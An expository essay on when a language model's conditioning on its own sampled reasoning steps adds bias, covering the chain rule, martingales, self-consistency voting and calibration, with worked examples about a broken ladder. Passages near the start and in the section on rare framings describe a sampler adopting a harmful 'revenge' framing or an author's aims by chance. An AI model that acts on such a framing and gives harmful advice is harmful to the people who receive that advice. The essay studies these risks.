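# When it is harmless for a model to condition on its own sampled reasoning

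## A model that reads back its own reasoning

A language model is a program that takes text as input and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To generate text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the model again on the longer input. This repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives this as the standard definition of a language model. After each draw, the text contains only the token drawn and not its probability, so a token that had a probability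 of 0.9 looks the same as one that had a probability of 0.05.

Many current models write out intermediate work before they answer. Let x stand for the question, z1, z2, ..., zn for the steps the model writes, and y for its final answer. If x is "Is 391 a prime number?", then z1 might be "Try the primes up to 19", z2 might be "17 times 23 is 391", and y would be "No". The steps z1 to zn together form a reasoning chain. What counts as one step is a matter of convenience. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, start a new step wherever the model writes "Alternatively"; other researchers cut the chain at every sentence or every token. The arithmetic is the same for any cut. Writing Q for the probabilities the model has learned, and reading the vertical bar as "given", the probability of a particular chain followed by a particular answer is

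Q(z1, ..., zn, y | x) = Q(z1 | x) × Q(z2 | x, z1) × ... × Q(y | x, z1, ..., zn).

Each factor has everything written so far to the right of its bar, including text that the model itself produced a moment earlier.

### Four terms from probability

One everyday case is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A commuter's train runs late on 20% of mornings. When it runs late, she misses the start of her first meeting nine times in ten. When it runs on time, she misses the start one time in ten. Multiplying these out gives a probability for every combination of train and meeting:

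| | Misses the start | Arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| Train late | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Train on time | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The table is a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of every combination of two or more things. Her colleagues in the meeting room see only whether her chair is empty, so for them the state of the train is a *latent variable*, something unobserved that explains what they do observe. To find how often she misses the start, they add up the left-hand column and get 0.26. This is *marginalising*, or averaging over the unobserved variable with each of its values weighted by its probability. If her chair is empty this morning, the probability that the train is late rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, which is 0.18 divided by 0.26. The new figure is the *posterior* probability, the probability after taking the available evidence into account.

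A reasoning chain can be treated as a latent variable, because someone who reads only the question and the answer does not see it. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) takes this approach and gives the chain a posterior distribution conditioned on both question and answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) instead defines the probability of an answer by summing over all chains, multiplying each chain's probability by the probability of the answer given that chain. The paper distinguishes this sum from the probability that the same model gives to the answer when it replies without a chain. The two probabilities can differ even though they come from the same weights.

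Nobody can compute that sum in full, because the number of possible chains is astronomical, but one can estimate it by running the model many times on one question and counting the answers. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, did this from every point along existing chains. They cut a chain at some token or sentence, let the model continue from there hundreds of times, and recorded the share of continuations that ended in each answer. The noise in these shares fell with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws. A single run, which is what a user normally gets, is one draw from the joint distribution of chain and answer.

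### A guess that later steps take as given

The model samples each step in a chain of reasoning from a range of possible steps, so it could have written a different one. Once written, the step becomes part of the input, alongside the question. In self-conditioning, the model treats this earlier sampled output as given when computing all later probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model what to do about a neighbour who has returned a borrowed ladder broken. The question could be about law or manners, or it could be the opening of a riddle. Say the model gives a legal opening a probability of 0.3 and happens to sample it. The next steps will probably discuss liability and small claims, because text with a legal opening usually continues that way. A random draw has then fixed what kind of problem the model takes this to be, and the reader of the answer may never learn that another framing was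 more likely. A chance turn of phrase might likewise make the reasoning resemble the work of a particular sort of author, with distinct views and aims, and the model would then continue that author's text. The worry is that a small accident near the start determines much of what follows, and that the later steps don't take into account that it was random.

There is evidence that early choices can strongly affect the rest of a model's text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed the hypothesis that some individual tokens, if sampled differently, would have led to very different text. Tests on GPT-3.5 across seven tasks supported it, and a few of the decisive tokens were just space characters. Later work by Bigelow and colleagues, using much larger samples, narrows the claim. Along most of a chain, the distribution over final answers stays flat or drifts slowly, and much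 of the abrupt variation in earlier, smaller samples was sampling noise. At a few forking points, though, the distribution changes abruptly, sometimes within a single token. Their data cover 100 multiple-choice questions and two models of 8 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a related pattern in several families of reasoning models. The chain often moves from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in one step, well before it ends, and the remaining steps do not change the answer's probability.

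Liao and colleagues sampled 64 chains for each of 60 competition mathematics problems, cut each chain after its first step, and made the model answer from that step alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output), accuracy at the end of the full chain was 40% lower on average when the answer from the first step had been wrong. This is a correlation, and a bad first step may partly be a sign that the model would have struggled with the problem anyway, although the gap remained when they grouped problems by difficulty. To test whether the first step affects the final answer, they also took a correct worked solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or by 10, and gave the result to the model as its own first step. Accuracy was 94.8% with the unaltered solution and 28.5% with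 the altered one. Because the model had not sampled the altered step itself, the experiment measures how strongly the model depends on a first step but doesn't show how often it would write such a bad one.

The first word of a model's reasoning can affect how long the reasoning runs, even when the word has no content. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose chains nearly always start with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Chains that start with "Okay" or "Alright" run much longer. To separate the first word's direct effect from the effect of the sentences it leads to, Liu and colleagues replaced the first token of an existing chain, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. On a set of school mathematics problems, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning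 from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, so the model was still drawing directly on the first token two hundred tokens later. Blocking attention to that token at the minority of positions most sensitive to it shrank the difference in length between "First" chains and "Okay" chains by 51 to 96%.

Writing a step, fixing it, and drawing the next step given the first is also the right way to draw from a joint distribution. To simulate the commuter's mornings, someone would first draw whether the train is late, with a 20% chance that it is, and then draw whether she misses the start of her meeting, with probability 0.9 if the train was late and 0.1 if it wasn't. On any one simulated morning, the first draw is a guess that the second treats as settled. Over many mornings, she still misses the start 26% of the time, which is the correct figure. Drawing the meeting without regard to the train just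 drawn would produce the wrong combinations of train and meeting.

So a forking point does not prove that there is a fault. The train is a forking point in the commuter's morning, and a model that samples correctly from a joint distribution with forks will produce chains with forks. A short proof shows that this reply holds exactly, provided that the probabilities at each step are those of the correct joint distribution. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as correct.

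### Three things "correct" can mean

It can mean the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to facts about the world, given the evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such a standard as the posterior obtained by conditioning a broad prior over causal models of the world on a fixed body of data. An ideal reasoner in this sense can still be wrong, because the data may be limited or misleading, so the paper keeps the posterior separate from the unknown true distribution. For example, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses 0.05 as an illustrative probability of this kind for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

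"Correct" can also mean faithful to human writing, so that the right probability for a continuation is how often people would have continued the text that way. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of documents, aims at this. But how often people write something is a poor guide to how often it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because few writers bother to mention that a banana is yellow. They also point out that models are biased towards "heads" when completing a sentence about a coin toss, even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

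The third candidate is Q, the distribution the model has actually learned. If Q is the standard, sampling token by token from Q without altering the probabilities is correct by definition, so the reply to the worry holds trivially. This is not reassuring, because it guarantees only that the chains are typical of the model, and the model may have learned to reason badly.

Two mistakes by GPT-3, both reported in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), show the difference between these standards. The model gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Here the learned distribution differed from the text distribution, since people who write out products mostly get them right, and better training should close the gap. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said the mirror shatters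 into a million pieces. People write about the seven years too, so a model that reproduced human text perfectly would give that answer as often as they do. Lin and colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods. On their 817 questions, the largest models were generally the least truthful, and the best model they tested was truthful on 58%, against 94% for a human participant. They had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the results overstate how often such errors arise in ordinary use, and the models are five years old. Neither limitation affects the logical point that a model can match human text and still get the facts wrong, and that more faithful imitation would not correct such errors.

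The same holds for chains of reasoning. If one in five people who write about a topic start from a superstition, a perfect model of their text will start one chain in five from that superstition and continue as a superstitious writer would. This sampling is unbiased relative to human text, but a fifth of the chains start from a claim that an ideal reasoner would reject given the evidence.

In the first-token experiment, an ideal reasoner would not change its probabilities for a mathematical answer because a solution starts with "Okay" instead of "To", since the opening word is no evidence about the answer. But when Liu and colleagues took short chains on harder problems, changed only the opening word to "Okay" and kept the next 49 tokens, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 58.6% to 78.1%, and the amount of remaining reasoning increased nearly sevenfold. This sensitivity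 is a fault by the standard of an ideal reasoner, but the model may still have been accurate as a model of its training text. Liu and colleagues suggest that certain expressions may co-occur with long reasoning in the training data, in which case the model has learned a real association.

The standards are easy to conflate because they all use the same symbols, with P for the correct distribution, in whichever sense is at issue, and Q for the learned one. Inferring P from a model's output also takes care. Wagner and Abend note that "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" are different strings for the same event, so their probabilities have to be added together when estimating the probability of heads. They add that a model trained to give the best single answer should not reproduce event probabilities. If a coin favours heads even slightly, such a model should always answer "heads", because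 that guess is right most often.

The question matters especially for Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor that estimates the probability of statements and has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want it to keep no memory between queries, and they warn that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query could turn it into an agent. But the 2026 design also lets the predictor reason in steps. It draws truth values for intermediate statements from its own probabilities and uses them to reach the answer, so its outputs become inputs within a single query.

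## Why sampling steps from the correct joint distribution adds no bias

The proof starts from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of b given a is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a. For a chain of two steps and an answer, writing every conditional probability as such a ratio gives

P(z1 | x) × P(z2 | x, z1) × P(y | x, z1, z2) = P(z1 | x) × [P(z1, z2 | x) / P(z1 | x)] × [P(z1, z2, y | x) / P(z1, z2 | x)].

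Each denominator on the right cancels against the term before it, and only P(z1, z2, y | x) is left. The same cancellation works for any number of steps, which gives the chain rule:

P(z1, ..., zn, y | x) = P(z1 | x) × P(z2 | x, z1) × ... × P(y | x, z1, ..., zn).

Suppose a program samples z1 from P(z1 | x), then samples z2 from P(z2 | x, z1) using the z1 it just drew, and continues in this way until it samples the answer y. The probability that it outputs a particular chain and answer is the product of these conditional probabilities. By the chain rule, that product is the joint probability of the chain and answer given x, so the program outputs every combination with the correct probability.

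The proof holds however long the chain is and however strongly later steps depend on early ones. Even a first step that determines every later step adds no bias, as long as the program draws it with the right probability. The proof does require the program to sample every step, including the first, from these conditional probabilities. When Liao and colleagues gave a model an altered solution as its own first step, they chose z1 themselves, so the result does not cover the chains that followed.

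Statisticians have long used this procedure to generate random data. Luc Devroye's textbook chapter *Multivariate Distributions* calls it the conditional distribution method, and one of its examples is the number of balls that land in each of several urns. A program can draw the count for the first urn, then the count for the second from the balls that remain, and so on, without simulating every throw. The method needs every conditional distribution in the sequence, and these are unknown for many problems. A language model computes such conditionals one token at a time. Machine-learning researchers usually call the procedure ancestral sampling, because each variable is drawn after the ones it depends on.

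### An example with two framings

Suppose the question is whether the neighbour who returned a borrowed ladder broken should pay for it. For simplicity, assume it can be framed only as a question about manners (A), with probability 0.7, or about law (B), with probability 0.3. The answer "yes" has probability 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, so its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

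If the model starts each chain by stating its framing, about 700 of 1,000 chains will take the question to be about manners, and about 630 of those will end in "yes". The other 300 or so will take it to be about law, and about 60 of those will end in "yes". That makes about 690 in total, which matches the correct probability of 0.69, even though each chain gives "yes" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.2 once it has stated its framing.

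A chain of reasoning often doesn't state its framing, so a reader has to infer it from the text. Suppose the framing is manners with probability 0.7 and law with probability 0.3. Before answering, the model may write the remark r, "He could at least have apologised", which has probability 0.6 in a discussion of manners and 0.2 in a discussion of law. Suppose also that once the framing is settled, the remark doesn't affect the answer. The probability that r appears is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If it appears, the probability of the manners framing rises to 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875.

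| | Chance | Probability of A | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remark appears | 0.48 | 0.875 | 0.8125 |
| The remark does not appear | 0.52 | about 0.538 | about 0.577 |
| Weighted average | | 0.7 | 0.69 |

A should become more probable after r, even though the model wrote r at random and learned nothing new about the ladder or the person asking. The framing and the remark are two parts of one joint draw, and a program can draw them in either order. It can draw the framing first, choosing A with probability 0.7, and then draw the remark given the framing. It can also draw the remark first, choosing r with probability 0.48, and then draw the framing given the remark, in which case writing r is already part of drawing the framing. Both orders produce A together with r in 42% of chains.

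If a program wrote r and then left A at 0.7 because it didn't treat its own remark as evidence, it would still answer "yes" 69% of the time. But it would get the combinations wrong, putting the complaint about the missing apology into a legal discussion in 14.4% of chains instead of 6%.

### The average over chains, and the path along one chain

The two averages in the table are cases of a general identity. Let z stand for a whole chain. Adding up the joint probability of z and y over all possible chains gives the probability of y alone, which is marginalising. By the chain rule, each term in that sum is P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), so

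P(y | x) = the sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

The right-hand side is the mean of P(y | x, z) when z is sampled from P(z | x). Averaging this probability over chains sampled from the correct distribution therefore gives P(y | x), apart from sampling noise, and in this sense the sampled steps add no bias. Even a single chain gives an unbiased estimate, although it may be far from the mean, as 0.9 and 0.2 are from 0.69.

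*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* defines the probability of an answer as this sum over chains. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the same sum and calls the division of the text into trace and answer "only a parsing convention", since the model assigns a probability to the whole text.

The identity also holds partway through a chain. After k steps, everything written so far can take the place of the question. Write Mk for P(y | x, z1, ..., zk), the probability of the answer y at that point, so that M0 is the probability before any reasoning. Averaging over the possible next steps gives

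the mean of P(y | x, z1, ..., zk, zk+1) over draws of zk+1 = P(y | x, z1, ..., zk),

or in short, the expected value of Mk+1 is Mk. A quantity with this property is a martingale. It follows that the average of Mk over many chains is M0 at every k, however long the chains are. It also follows that someone who has read the chain so far and knows all the probabilities cannot predict whether "yes" will gain or lose on average from there.

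A martingale can be more likely to rise than to fall. After the remark about the apology, the probability of "yes" is 0.8125. If the next step states the framing, this probability has an 87.5% chance of rising by 0.0875, to 0.9, and a 12.5% chance of falling by 0.6125, to 0.2, so the expected change is zero. Seeing the probability rise in a few chains therefore doesn't prove bias, because the sample may be missing the rare chains that would balance them.

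The result applies to a fixed answer y, which is the same event throughout the chain. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a different quantity, the probabilities for the next answer when a language model answers one question repeatedly within a single text. The next answer is a new event at every step, so the chain rule does not make these probabilities a martingale. Suppose a writer picks "yes" or "no" at random for the first answer and always writes "no" for the second. The probability that the next answer is "yes" drops from 0.5 to 0, although the text comes from a single consistent joint distribution. The probability that the *second* answer is "yes" was 0 from the start. For next-answer probabilities to form a martingale, every future answer must have the same distribution given the answers so far. Whether language models come close to that is an empirical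 question.

### Statistical methods that invent data

Statisticians deliberately invent data, treat it as given and still obtain correct results. Martin Tanner and Wing Wong published one such method, data augmentation, in 1987, and Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, recount how it works. A statistician wants the posterior of an unknown quantity θ given data d. The calculation is intractable, but it would be simple if some further unobserved quantity z, such as a missing measurement, were known. Two equations connect them:

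- p(θ | d) is the average of p(θ | d, z) over z drawn from p(z | d);
- p(z | d) is the average of p(z | θ, d) over θ drawn from p(θ | d).

Both are the averaging identity. Each needs the other's result, so Tanner and Wong started from a rough guess and alternated between drawing values of z given the current values of θ and drawing values of θ given the current values of z. Every value of z is made up, then used to draw θ as if it had been measured. The draws of θ nevertheless approach the correct posterior. Tanner and Wong recall that some of the more dogmatic Bayesians of the 1980s thought random simulation was contrary to Bayesian principles. Within a few years, it became a mainstay of Bayesian statistics.

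Data augmentation starts from a guess, so it has to run for a while before its draws settle on the right distribution. Ancestral sampling is exact on the first pass because it draws each step from the correct conditional distribution.

Predictive resampling is closer to a reasoning chain. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the view that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, because anyone who had seen the entire population would know the quantity of interest exactly. Their program draws the next observation from its predictive distribution, adds it to the data as if it were real, updates the prediction, and repeats this many times. It then computes the quantity from the enlarged data set, and many such runs give a distribution of values. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that this distribution is the usual posterior if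 the predictions come from an ordinary Bayesian model.

The first example has ten real observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and the posterior for that mean is centred on 1.84. Each run adds 1,000 invented observations. The estimate settles on a different value in each run, and these values spread out around 1.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, just as the posterior from the ten real observations does. The invented observations therefore neither shift the centre nor reduce the uncertainty across runs.

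In the simplest version, the program draws one of the existing observations at random and adds a copy of it. Suppose seven of ten observations are "yes". If the first draw is "yes", the share of "yes" rises to 8/11, or about 0.727. Otherwise it falls to 7/11, or about 0.636. The average of these shares, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.7. Each draw makes the same result more likely next time, so a run that begins with several draws of "yes" may end with a share far above 0.7. But the average over runs stays at 0.7, so this self-reinforcement does not bias the sampling.

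In this version the prediction for the next observation is itself a martingale. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that the match with the ordinary posterior holds when the data are exchangeable (their order makes no difference to their joint probability) and the predictions follow from that joint distribution. Fong and colleagues also want to use predictions that do not come from a Bayesian model. They require these to satisfy the martingale condition, so that resampling "does not introduce any new information or bias". A designer who chooses next-observation predictions without this constraint may well violate the condition.

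### When the world answers back

All the draws so far come from one joint distribution. The result can fail when some of the text comes from elsewhere. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert, in which the opened box always contains the prize.

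Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, as its learned probabilities imply. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. The correct probability is one half. If the model had also sampled the contents of the box, it would have imitated the expert's records perfectly. The error arises because the real contents are already fixed, and the model's choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about them. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model may infer what the actions will cause but nothing about the facts that would have led an expert to choose them. The model then assigns the correct probability of one half.

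In the ladder example, the person asking had either manners or law in mind before the model wrote anything. If the model writes the remark about the apology and then receives another message from that person, the right probability that they meant manners is still 0.7 before taking the message into account. The figure of 0.875 describes the text the model is producing, not what the person meant. This problem may arise when a chain includes search results, program output or a person's reply, but not when it runs from question to answer without outside input.

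### Coherence without correctness

A language model's next-token probabilities always multiply out to a joint distribution Q, even if its weights are random. If the software samples from these probabilities without altering them, the chain rule, the averaging identity and the martingale property all hold exactly with Q in place of P. Every such model is coherent in the sense that the probabilities it samples from form one joint distribution.

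A coherent Q can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives the manners framing a probability of 0.95 where P gives it 0.7, and otherwise matches P. It will answer "yes" in 86.5% of its chains instead of 69%. The probability of "yes" along its chains is still a martingale under Q, with an average of 0.865 at every step. Sampling more chains will bring the estimate closer to 0.865, and checking the identities will not reveal the error.

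Comparing models that process text in different orders can reveal a gap between Q and P. The chain rule gives the same joint probability whether the tokens are taken forward, backward, or in a scrambled order. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves from this that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, should not depend on the order if the probabilities all come from one true distribution. The paper notes that empirical studies have nevertheless reported differences between orders. At least some of the learned distributions must therefore differ from P.

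Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a model's immediate answer will match its average answer after reasoning. A question followed directly by "yes" is a different text from the same question followed by 300 words of reasoning and then "yes", and the chain rule doesn't connect the probabilities Q gives them. A model could answer "yes" to the ladder question half the time when told to answer immediately and 69% of the time after reasoning, while sampling faithfully from Q in both cases. For an ideal reasoner the two probabilities would be equal, because the evidence is the same and P(y | x) is a single number. If they differ, at least one must be wrong, but both could be wrong even if they agree.

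Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured a related gap in seven current models. The study was done with Scientist AI in mind, since a well-trained predictor of that kind should give the same probability for an event directly as by averaging over its hidden causes. Each test item contained records, such as an inspection log for a machine with one of three possible faults. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. By the averaging identity, the event's probability should equal the average of its probabilities given each cause, weighted by how probable each cause is. The study used the models' stated probabilities and did not average over sampled chains, so it tests whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other but does not test its sampling.

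GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the combined ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent of the seven, the gap was 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near one half. All the models were nearly coherent when the items stated every number and required only calculation. The largest gaps came from items that described the evidence only in words and asked about a claim with several linked parts. Asking the same questions in three wordings showed that some of the inconsistency was instability, which averaging would reduce. Four of the models had a gap that persisted across wordings, though it was small in GPT-6.1 Sol.

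The same models' errors were much larger than their inconsistencies. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its combined answers by 0.08 in log-odds on average, but from the true probabilities by 0.34. Part of that error was unavoidable, because many items gave only verbal descriptions such as "usually" where the true answer depended on an exact number. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors, partly because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Which answer was more accurate depended on the model. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly inconsistent, the answer combined from hidden causes was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error.

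## What the exact result does not promise about a single chain

Suppose a model had none of these errors, so that its distribution Q matched P, the distribution of an ideal reasoner, at every step. Over many chains, it would produce each combination of steps and answer as often as the ideal reasoner would. But the person who asks about the ladder normally reads one chain, and can infer little about its quality from the fact that the frequencies are correct.

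### The figure at the end of one chain

The ideal reasoner gives "yes" a probability of 0.69, while a chain that has stated its framing gives it 0.9 or 0.2. Either probability is right for its framing, but the model picked the framing at random, and the person who asked already had manners or law in mind. The probability at the end of a single chain is therefore a random sample, and the model's belief is the average over all the chains it might have written.

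The Brier score shows what it costs to confuse the two. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Even an ideal forecaster incurs the first term. The second is the penalty for reporting anything other than p. Reporting 0.69 gives an expected score of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214. Reporting the figure from one chain adds an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49², or about 0.103, for a total of about 0.317. This penalty is the variance of the reported figure, so averaging the figures from k independent chains divides it by k. With ten chains, the expected score is about 0.224.

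Bias behaves differently. The last section described a model that gives the manners framing a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.7, and so answers "yes" too often. Its expected scores compare with those of the correct sampler as follows:

| Chains averaged | Correct sampler | Model that gives manners 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.247 |
| Unlimited | 0.214 | 0.245 |

With a single chain, the biased model does better than the unbiased sampler because its estimates vary less. The unbiased sampler does better once the estimates from three or more chains are averaged.

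*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves the same split for chains that end in a bare answer. The squared error of the share of chains that reach an answer is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the model's own probability for that answer and n is the number of chains, plus a model error that more sampling does not change. A bare "yes" or "no" is noisier than a probability because it adds one more random draw. The share of "yes" among ten chains has an expected Brier score of 0.235, against 0.224 for the average of the ten probabilities.

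Forecasting systems show how large the two parts can be. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the mean of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, run independently with a search service, had a Brier score of 0.142, against 0.152 for single forecasts. If the ten were statistically independent, averaging removed nine tenths of the variance, so the variance of a single forecast was about 0.011 and more runs could not have brought the score below about 0.141. Averaging improved consistency more, with an error measure for forecasts of a statement and its negation falling by 76%. In *CHAIN* (2026), averaging five forecasts by DeepSeek-V3 lowered the Brier score only from 0.235 to 0.231 across eight data sets, so most of that model's error did not come from random variation between runs.

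*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) restates a classical identity that explains such differences. The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus a term for how much they disagree. The average forecast is therefore never worse than the individual forecasts are on average, but it is no better when they all make the same mistake. A predictor such as Scientist AI, whose purpose is to report probabilities, would have to report such an average or learn to compute it directly.

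### Averaging and voting

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned averaging over chains into a widely used technique, which they described as "sample-and-marginalize". They sampled 40 chains for each question, ignored the reasoning, and returned the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% when it always took the most likely next token and 74.4% with this vote.

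Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that chain and answer, and accuracy fell to 59.9%. Based on the averaging identity, one reason may be that likely chains already appear more often in the sample, so the extra weight counts their probability twice. A chain's raw probability also shrinks with its length, which favours short chains. When they corrected the weights for length, accuracy recovered to 74.1%.

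A majority vote keeps less information than an average over the same chains. In the ladder example, the share of chains that end in "yes" estimates the belief of 0.69, but the vote keeps only the winning answer. With 11 chains from the correct sampler, "yes" wins about 91% of the time, and with 101 chains it practically always wins. This helps anyone who needs a single answer, because one sampled answer is right with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57%, while answering "yes" every time is right 69% of the time. But treating the winning answer as certain would give an expected Brier score of 0.31, hardly better than the figure from one chain.

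Voting also hurts on any question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, because more samples make that answer more certain to win. *Best-of-∞* (2025) studies the limit, where the number of votes grows without bound and the vote returns the answer with the highest probability under the model. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. It lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved a lot. Both are small models without special training in reasoning, so the rates may not carry over to stronger ones. The rates also don't prove that the models sampled from a bad distribution, since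 even an ideal reasoner's favourite answer could be wrong more than half the time on hard questions with four options.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* presents a recent successor that lies between sampling and voting. Its target is each answer's total probability over all chains, raised to a power K and rescaled so that the results add up to 1. With K = 1, this is ordinary sampling. In the ladder example, K = 2 raises "yes" from 0.69 to about 0.83, and K = 4 raises it to about 0.96. As K grows, the method approaches a majority vote. To approximate the target, the program samples several chains and then writes one answer whose tokens are probable given all of them.

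Unlike voting, this method doesn't require answers to match word for word. Two correct programs rarely match, so votes are split among them. With 32 chains per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 34.9% of a set of programming contest problems with this method, compared with 30.9% by voting and 29.6% with single samples. On mathematics problems, where a program can check whether two answers are equal, voting did slightly better, with 93.2% against 92.8%. Both methods are meant to find the most probable answer, so neither gives the model's belief.

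### Rare framings

Suppose P gives 1% to another framing, in which the person wants to get even with the neighbour. A correct sampler will open about 100 of 10,000 chains with it, give or take ten. The chain rule does not return such a chain to manners or law. Later steps are conditioned on the framing, so the sampler correctly continues with advice on revenge.

The effect on the final result depends on how people use the chains. If a program averages a probability over many chains, a framing with a probability of 1% can move the average by at most one percentage point. A majority vote over short answers will almost always discard it. But if each chain's answer goes straight to a different person, or each chain's plan goes into effect, the other chains don't offset it. A service that handles a million such questions would send out about 10,000 answers written for someone who wants revenge.

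An ideal reasoner with the same beliefs would treat the 1% differently. It would hold all the framings in view, weigh what each possible reply would do under each of them, and give one reply. If bad advice to a vengeful person does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary answer does good, the 1% outweighs everything else, and the reasoner would choose its words accordingly. A sampler picks a framing by lottery and replies as though it were certain. Its frequencies are unbiased, but whether they are harmless depends on the stakes, which do not enter the sampling at all. (How probable it is that a harmful character takes over a real model's chain is a separate, empirical question.)

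Drawing more chains raises the chance that at least one has the rare framing, to about 10% with ten chains and 63% with a hundred. This matters when something other than a plain average combines them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. Single runs were unstable. Some missed a key fact or persisted with a wrong base rate, and randomness alone produced an occasional outlier. When another model read all the forecasts and combined them, it gave the outliers too much weight, and the result was substantially less accurate than the plain mean. The system worked when that model instead looked for disagreements and ran new searches to settle them. The outliers are the system's closest equivalent to a rare framing, although many had more ordinary causes.

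### When evidence arrives from outside

A chain may also include material that the model did not write. Suppose that after its first remark, the model looks up earlier posts by the person who asked about the ladder and finds one asking what a new ladder costs. Call this post o, and let its probability be 0.3 if the person has manners in mind (A) and 0.6 if they have law in mind (B). The correct starting point is still 0.7, whatever the model has written, so by Bayes' rule the correct posterior for A is

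0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.538.

Now suppose the model counts its remark r, "He could at least have apologised", as evidence of what the person meant, and also counts the absence of the remark when it writes something else. It then starts from 0.875 or 0.538 instead of 0.7. (That the second figure equals the correct posterior is a coincidence.)

| | Chance | A before o | A after o | "Yes" after o |
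|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes r | 0.48 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| It doesn't write r | 0.52 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.458 |
| Average over chains | | 0.7 | 0.565 | 0.595 |
| Correct | | 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.577 |

One chain now leans towards "yes" and the other towards "no" on the same evidence, because of a remark the model made at random. This error does not average out, unlike the spread between chains in the earlier examples. The two starting points average to 0.7 before o arrives. Afterwards the average is 0.565, and sampling more chains will not bring it to 0.538.

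The average is wrong because r and o no longer come from one joint draw. In the model's joint distribution, o has a probability of about 0.34 after r and 0.44 without it, because r is associated with manners and o with law. If the model wrote both itself, chains with r would contain o less often than chains without r, and the average over the chains that contain o would be exactly 0.538. But o is a real post that exists whatever the model wrote, so it appears in chains with r just as often as in chains without r.

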